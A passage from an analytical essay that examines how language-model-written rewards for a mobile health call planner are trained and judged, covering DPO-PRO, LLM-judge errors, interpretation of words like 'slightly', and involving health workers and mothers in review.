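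DPO-PRO also improved by almost 29 points when its training data got worse, which is strange. Kim and colleagues found smaller rises in a test on chatbot answers, and suggest that noise keeps a model from learning accidental patterns. That would favour cautious training in general, but DPO-PRO is also more cautious than ordinary DPO when no noise is added, and there it lost to ordinary DPO. Chance may play a part. The standard errors in the chatbot test cover only the graded answers, and if the same is true here, they leave out differences between training runs.

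The chatbot test used UltraFeedback, a collection of 60,000 compared pairs of answers, and a separate scoring model as the grader. With Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, DPO-PRO won 17.7% of comparisons without added noise, against 14.2% for ordinary DPO. At α = 0.3, DPO-PRO won 22.7% and ordinary DPO won 21.5%, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers also tried a version with ρ = 0, which uses the judged probabilities without adjusting them. It won 15.3% without added noise, so part of DPO-PRO's advantage came from using probabilities instead of only recording which answer won. They report no ρ = 0 version for the call-list task.

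An earlier workshop paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), reports nearly opposite results from a similar chatbot test with the same model. Every method got worse as noise increased, and at α = 0.3 ordinary DPO beat all three versions of DPO-PRO. DPO-PRO performed better at α = 0.6, where more than half of the judgements are reversed.

### Results against the Decision-Language Model

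| Method | Win rate | Reward under human-designed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 35.5% ± 5.0 | 6,073 ± 89 |
| DPO-PRO | 32.2% ± 4.9 | 5,687 ± 112 |

Kim and colleagues call the two methods comparable, and their win rates are, given the margins of error. But DPO-PRO earned 6.4% less reward under functions that people had written, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors if the two figures are independent. We can't tell whether 6.4% is a small part of the improvement or most of it without knowing how much reward the programme's old policy would earn. The comparison also leaves out ordinary DPO. If ordinary DPO's 55% score without added noise comes from the same kind of grading, it would have beaten both methods, at the same cost per instruction as DPO-PRO.

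The clearest advantage of fine-tuning is that the model writes a single reward, in a time that doesn't depend on the number of mothers. The Decision-Language Model simulates every mother for each candidate reward, so the time it needs for an instruction grows in proportion to their number. With fine-tuning, the planner still has to compute indices for the reward, but only once. However, nobody sees simulated results before the reward is final unless the programme adds a check.

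### What the fine-tuned models wrote

The papers print two pairs of rewards from models that trained on noisy judgements. For "Prioritize midday calls and NGO-registered users", the models wrote

- ordinary DPO: `s + 3 * (10:30–12:30 and NGO) + 2 * (12:30–3:00 and NGO)`
- DPO-PRO: `s + 3 * (12:30–3:00 and NGO)`

where s is 1 if the woman is engaging. Kim and colleagues present the narrower definition of midday as a sign of useful caution. The other instruction was to prefer young and elderly women, and there ordinary DPO also gave bonuses for low education and low income. DPO-PRO dropped the income bonus but kept the one for education, which nobody had asked for.

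Taken literally, these bonuses wouldn't change any calls, because the planner receives them whether or not it calls the woman. The real code may multiply the bonuses by s, as the Decision-Language Model's rewards do. If it doesn't, the two methods' rewards lead to the same policy, and a judge who prefers one of them is reacting to the code or to chance differences in the simulation.

### When the judge misreads the instruction

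DPO-PRO corrects for split votes, but not for a judge that misreads an instruction the same way every time, because that judge's votes agree. Suppose the instruction is to give slightly more calls to poor mothers, and one reward gives them 36% of the calls while another gives them 75%. GPT-4o-mini is prompted to choose the "most effective" reward, so it might choose the 75% one in all ten votes. Then q is 1, the square root is 0, and DPO-PRO trains on the mistake exactly as ordinary DPO would.

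A larger ρ doesn't solve this. Suppose nine of ten votes go to the 75% reward, while health workers would choose it only 20% of the time. For the worst value to reach 0.2, ρ would have to be about 5.4. The model would then learn nothing from a nine-to-one vote, even where the judge was right, and unanimous mistakes would still go uncorrected. Kim and colleagues suggest lowering labels of exactly 1 slightly, for instance to 0.95. With ρ at 0.1, the worst value is then 0.88, so the model still learns the wrong preference with high confidence when the votes are unanimously mistaken.

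More votes from the same judge don't help much either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) treats a model's vote as a mixture of bias and random noise, and averaging removes only the noise. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes. For Qwen3, a family of open models, it was 0.94 to 0.97 on a test with deliberately misleading answers. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. For MiniMax models the correlation was lower, at 0.66 to 0.71. Combining different models also helped less than it would if their errors were independent. The study did not test GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and its repeated votes may be less alike.

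The order of the candidates could cause another shared error. Kim and colleagues shuffled the two answers when GPT-4o-mini graded chatbots, but they don't describe doing so for the training judgements on rewards. If the order stayed the same across all ten votes, a tendency to choose the first candidate would look like agreement.

Only someone who knows what the instruction meant can detect such errors. Having health workers judge all 9,500 pairs would be expensive, but they could check a sample of the pairs on which the judge was unanimous, because DPO-PRO applies no correction to those. The sample should include instructions with words such as "slightly", for which the reward that favours a group most is often the wrong choice.

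## How closely the results match what people meant

A planner can get a health worker's instruction wrong in several ways, and a researcher can check for each of them separately. For "slightly more calls to poor mothers", four questions cover most of what could go wrong:

- Do the extra calls go to the women she had in mind?
- If she changes "slightly" to "strongly", do those women get more calls?
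- Would she accept the size of the increase, given what it costs?
- Do other women gain or lose calls in a way that she would reject?

A programme can answer the question about stronger words without asking anyone. It can run the same instruction with three or four different degree words and compare the call lists, repeating each version several times because a language model's output varies between runs. Only the person who gave the instruction can answer the other questions, because they depend on which women she meant by "poor" and how many weeks of engagement she would give up for them.

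### What stood in for the person

Four studies tested language-model rewards on restless bandits, and none of them reports asking that person. They used substitutes instead.

| Study | Substitute for what the person meant | Degree words in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Behari and colleagues | The researchers' own reward for each instruction | "slight" or "slightly" in all 16 |
| Verma and colleagues, *Balancing Act* | Engagement of the women with the lowest or highest value of a feature | None |
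| Xiong and Tambe | The named group's share of calls | "slightly" |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini's choice between two policies, and the rewards that Behari and colleagues wrote | No comparison between words |

None of the four compared a weak degree word with a strong one. The closest evidence is Tabach's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, which set shares of working time and involved no planner.

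Behari and colleagues came closest to involving the programme's staff. They worked with ARMMAN to make sure the instructions reflected health experts' goals, so the instructions are probably realistic. But the paper reports no ratings from ARMMAN's staff of the resulting policies.

Two of the substitute measures have no upper limit. In *Balancing Act*, a policy scores higher the more it raises engagement in the named groups, which suits an instruction to "prioritize" them. Xiong and Tambe judge success by the rise in the named group's share of calls, and they present an increase from 22% to 75% for low-income mothers as a successful correction of a biased policy. But the instruction was only to "slightly prefer" these mothers. A smaller increase could have been closer to the intended preference, but it would have looked like a weaker result.

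The grade can also depend on how researchers interpret an ordinary word such as "low". Verma and colleagues checked this on artificial data by counting one, two or three brackets as "low" or "high". For the same policies, the Decision-Language Model's combined gain for the two named groups was 3.9% with one bracket, 5.4% with two and 1.9% with three, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points. Their main finding, that using simulator scores leads to better choices of reward, held under all three definitions.

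Kim and colleagues used a language model as the judge because human annotation would have been costly. The AAAI conference version of their paper grades six fine-tuned models in two ways, by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and by the reward earned under the functions that Behari and colleagues wrote. If both measures captured what people meant, they should put the models in roughly the same order. With added noise in the training data, the two orders were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order). Without added noise, the correlation was only 0.2, and the model that ranked last on reward ranked fourth on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. The scores were close together and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so chance could explain the disagreement as well as some of the agreement.

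### One instruction, rewards from 1.2 to 21

Behari and colleagues print examples of Gemini Pro's rewards beside their own reference rewards. For the instruction to "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution", with *s* equal to 1 in a week when a woman is engaging, the three rewards are:

- reference: `0.1s + 2s × (oldest)`
- Gemini Pro before reflection: `0.6s + 0.4s × (oldest)`
- Gemini Pro after reflection: `s + 0.2s × (oldest)`

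The reference reward values an engaging week at 2.1 for one of the oldest women and 0.1 for anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. The ratio is 1.67 to 1 in Gemini Pro's first reward and 1.2 to 1 in its reward after reflection. Most people would probably find 1.2 a better translation of "slightly" than 21, but the researchers treat 21 as the correct answer. They also cite this example as one where reflection may refine the weights, even though reflection moved the ratio further from 21.

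The average score for this instruction still rose, from 0.91 before reflection to 0.99 after it. ARMMAN's old reward, which ignores age, scored 0.41. The next table compares the ratios and scores for all three instructions in the paper's figure of examples. The reference ratio is 21 for each.

| Instruction | Ratio before reflection | Ratio after reflection | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
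| Oldest | 1.67 | 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Youngest and oldest | 5.25 for younger women, 3.5 for older | 141 for the youngest, 101 for the oldest | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| "Technically challenged" | 16 | 21 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The scores are averages over 200 runs and the printed rewards are single examples, so a reward in the table may not be typical of the runs behind its score. Still, there is no sign that a high score requires a ratio close to 21. The first reward for "youngest and oldest" also favours the second-youngest and second-oldest of the five age brackets, so it favours every woman who is not between 31 and 40, yet the average score for that instruction was a perfect 1.00.

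A reward with a ratio of 1.2 can do this well against a reference of 21, likely because the score depends only on what the policy achieves, and different rewards can produce nearly the same policy. Each simulation had 48 women, and probably only a few were in the oldest bracket. A small extra weight may be enough for the planner to call those few whenever a call would help, in which case raising the ratio to 21 would change almost nothing.

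The score can therefore detect a policy that neglects the women in the reference, but it is a poor test of whether the planner favours them too much. A policy scores higher if it gains one week of engagement from one of the oldest women, even if it loses up to 20 from everyone else. A health worker who wanted to favour the oldest women slightly would be unlikely to accept that trade.

The reference may also favor the wrong women. It defines the oldest as those aged 51 to 60, but ARMMAN calls pregnant women and new mothers, few of whom can be over 50. A health worker who asks for a focus on older mothers could easily mean women over 35 or 40. In another run, Gemini Pro responded to this instruction with a reward for women over 40. That might be closer to what the health worker means, but it scores lower on precision because it includes women the reference leaves out.

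That other reward had a ratio of 21 to 1, and the candidate it beat had 2.33 to 1. The paper thus contains four rewards that the same model wrote for the same sentence, with ratios of 1.2, 1.67, 2.33 and 21. In a large programme where many women compete for the last calls, these rewards could lead to very different call lists.

### How the reference decides the score

The 800-mother simulation shows how much the choice of reference matters when the favoured group is large. The table scores five call lists for an instruction to favour low-income mothers. It uses Behari and colleagues' scale, on which 0 is random calling and 1 is the best result under the reference. One column uses their 21 to 1 ratio, and the other uses the 1.2 to 1 ratio that Gemini Pro wrote for older women.

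| Low-income share of calls | Low-income mothers engaged | Other mothers engaged | Score, reference of 21 | Score, reference of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (no bonus) | 158 | 297 | −0.48 | 0.70 |
| 36% | 192 | 261 | −0.18 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 225 | 223 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 280 | 152 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 330 | 62 | 1.00 | −0.62 |

A health worker who asked for slightly more calls to low-income mothers might be happy with a list that gives them 36% of calls. With a reference of 21, that list scores worse than calling women at random, and a list that calls only low-income mothers gets a perfect score. With a reference of 1.2, the 36% list is close to perfect and the 100% list is the worst of the five. Neither column shows what she meant, so to choose a reference, someone would have to ask her how many other women's engaging weeks she would give up for one from a low-income mother.

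Averages can also hide how often an instruction fails. The main chart in Behari and colleagues' paper shows interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes the comparison between methods more stable, but a health worker gets only one reward for her instruction, and it could come from the worst quarter.

The prompt surrounding an instruction also affects the result. Behari and colleagues repeated their test with prompts that told Gemini Pro to reason step by step. For the instruction to focus slightly on the bottom 12.5% of incomes, the score after reflection was 0.62, compared with 0.97 in the main test. The standard error was 0.08, so 0.62 is hard to distinguish from the old reward's 0.51. The health worker's instruction was the same in both tests, so the system's usefulness to her would have depended on how an engineer wrote the prompt.

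### What a group's total can hide

A group can get the right number of calls overall while some of its members get none. In the 800-mother simulation, a bonus on income alone produces a list that gives 75% of calls to low-income mothers but none to the 100 who are also older and less educated, a quarter of the low-income group. These women got no calls before the bonus either, and 25 of them are engaged in an average week with or without it. If the health worker had them in mind when she asked for more calls to poor mothers, the system did not do what she wanted, even though its coverage figure more than tripled.

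Most of the calls that the same list redirects had gone to women she may never have thought about. Calls to high-income mothers with little education fall from 167 a week to 12, and the number of these 200 mothers who are engaged falls from 147 to 40. It's unclear from her instruction whether she would accept this because their incomes are high or object because they have little schooling.

Xiong and Tambe chart the calls to each type of mother under each preference, so a reader can look for side effects of this kind, but they don't score them. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues do score unintended shifts, but their measure counts every shift as harmful. If less educated mothers gained engaging weeks as a by-product, the policy would score worse, even though many health workers would welcome the gain. Preferring small shifts is therefore a cautious default, but it doesn't replace asking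 the health worker which changes they would reject.

Some side effects can't be measured with the available data. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, which protects the women's privacy, and the researchers also left out anonymised information on pregnancy history. Behari and colleagues describe language as an important sign of ethnicity in India, and one of their instructions favours Hindi speakers. If that instruction moved calls from one religious community or caste to another, the recorded features would not show it.

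### Letting health workers see the effect

*PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an application that shows health workers in a large mobile health programme in India the consequences of a preference before anyone makes a call. A health worker types her preference, and a language model searches for reward functions that fit it. The application then shows how the new reward changes outcomes for different demographic groups.

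This display could resolve much of what the substitutes leave open. A health worker who sees the low-income share go from 22% to 75% can tell that the system has gone too far without understanding the reward function. She could also try "moderately" in place of "slightly" and see whether anything changes. But the display helps only with the groups it includes, and Verma and colleagues demonstrated the application in simulation. The abstract includes no feedback from health workers who used the application, so it is not evidence that they understood the charts or preferred the new policies.

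Researchers in games and robotics have run small tests with people. In the tests by Ma and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues, people judged whether a robot's behaviour suited a request or situation that someone else had supplied. Kwon and colleagues' pilot comes closer to testing faithfulness, because its ten users rated whether a negotiating program matched the style they themselves preferred.

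In a similar test for call lists, a health worker would write her instruction before seeing any results. She would also note which women it covers, what range of shares of the calls she would accept for them, and how much total engagement she would give up. She would then choose among five unlabelled lists: the old one, the system's list, and three that favour the group more or less strongly. Even 30 instructions could reveal a clear preference for the system's list, because if she chose at random, she would pick it 12 or more times only about 1% of the time. When she chose another list, its share of calls to the group would show whether the system had favoured them too much or too little.

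Writing down the range beforehand matters because the charts could influence the health worker. If she had no figure in mind, she may accept 50% simply because it is on the screen. Her answers could also vary from day to day. Kim and colleagues point out that people's judgements are subjective and that the same annotator may decide differently at different times. Repeating some of the choices a few weeks later would show how consistent she is, which limits how closely any system can be expected to match her.

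### The case for cautious use

An organisation that waits for perfect evidence will keep using its old reward, which also may not match what people want. ARMMAN's reward counts only engagement, and in the 800-mother simulation a similar reward leaves half of the low-income mothers without any calls. Health workers who think this is wrong currently depend on engineers to change it. With a language model, they can try a change in minutes, see its simulated effects, and reject it without harming the mothers.

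Human review would catch some of the mistakes in the studies, such as bonuses for the wrong age group. It works best when the reviewer sees the old list, the new list and the difference between them in numbers of women, because a share or a normalised score is harder to judge.

In their discussion of ethics, Behari and colleagues suggest a further safeguard, which is to use the system only for separate, additional calls to underrepresented groups. Every woman would still receive the recorded messages, and she could request a live call by ringing a free number and hanging up. If a programme like the one in the 800-mother simulation added 40 calls for low-income mothers to its existing 400, those mothers' share of calls would rise from 22% to 29% and nobody would lose a call. A misreading of "slightly" could then waste at most 40 calls. But the experiments don't test this arrangement. They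 apply the new reward to the whole budget, so more calls for one group mean fewer for others.

Reviewing simulated results can't correct errors in the simulation. Only about 1,500 of the 7,668 women in ARMMAN's data (20%) were assigned a live call, so the estimated effect of a call on a small group, such as women over 50 or Kannada speakers, must rest on very few cases. A health worker could approve a list because the charts show a gain for her chosen group, but that gain might not appear when the calls begin. A field trial would have to measure each group's listening, with enough women in the group to detect a change.

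Behari and colleagues tested only English instructions and call for tests in Indian languages. The women in their data speak Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and Kannada, and many of the health workers who call them may prefer to write in those languages. Since translation greatly changed some of the prices in Cedro and colleagues' experiment, a programme should check that "slightly" and its Hindi equivalent lead to similar lists.

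Some of the models in these studies, such as the early Gemini Pro and GPT-4o-mini, are old by late 2026 standards. A newer model would probably make fewer errors that anyone can recognise, such as confusing a feature number or adding an irrelevant group. It would still have to ask the health worker, or learn from her earlier choices, to find the right size for a bonus.

### Who gives the instruction

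How faithful a result is also depends on whose intent it is judged against. Behari and colleagues write about public health experts, Xiong and Tambe about programme managers, and both papers by Verma and colleagues about grassroots health workers. These people know different things. A health worker may know that women in one neighbourhood share phones and miss their messages, while a manager sees the budget and the totals for the whole programme. If the worker asks for more calls to her neighbourhood and the manager wants to protect overall engagement, a system that does exactly what one of them meant can still fail to do what the other wanted.

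In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues suggest that their method could combine instructions from several users. The software would score each person's request and choose a compromise. Someone would still have to decide who may submit a request and whether a manager's counts for more than a health worker's. If the scores were simply added, a team of ten workers making the same request would outweigh one worker who speaks for a small group.

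The mothers give no instructions in any of these studies. They agreed to the collection of their data, and ARMMAN's ethics committee approved its use, but that consent doesn't give them a say in who gets priority. Behari and colleagues stress participatory design, democratic criteria for allocation and each woman's right to refuse a call. A woman can ask for a call or decline one, but she has no way to know when a new instruction moves her down the list.

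Mothers could take part without writing prompts. A programme could show a panel of them several call lists, described in plain terms, and ask which groups should come first and which losses would be unfair. The mothers may disagree with the health workers. Some poor mothers might prefer that calls go to women who have stopped listening, whatever their income, and others might not want a call meant for "the poor" at all. A programme won't find out about these preferences if it checks its lists only with the person who typed the instruction.
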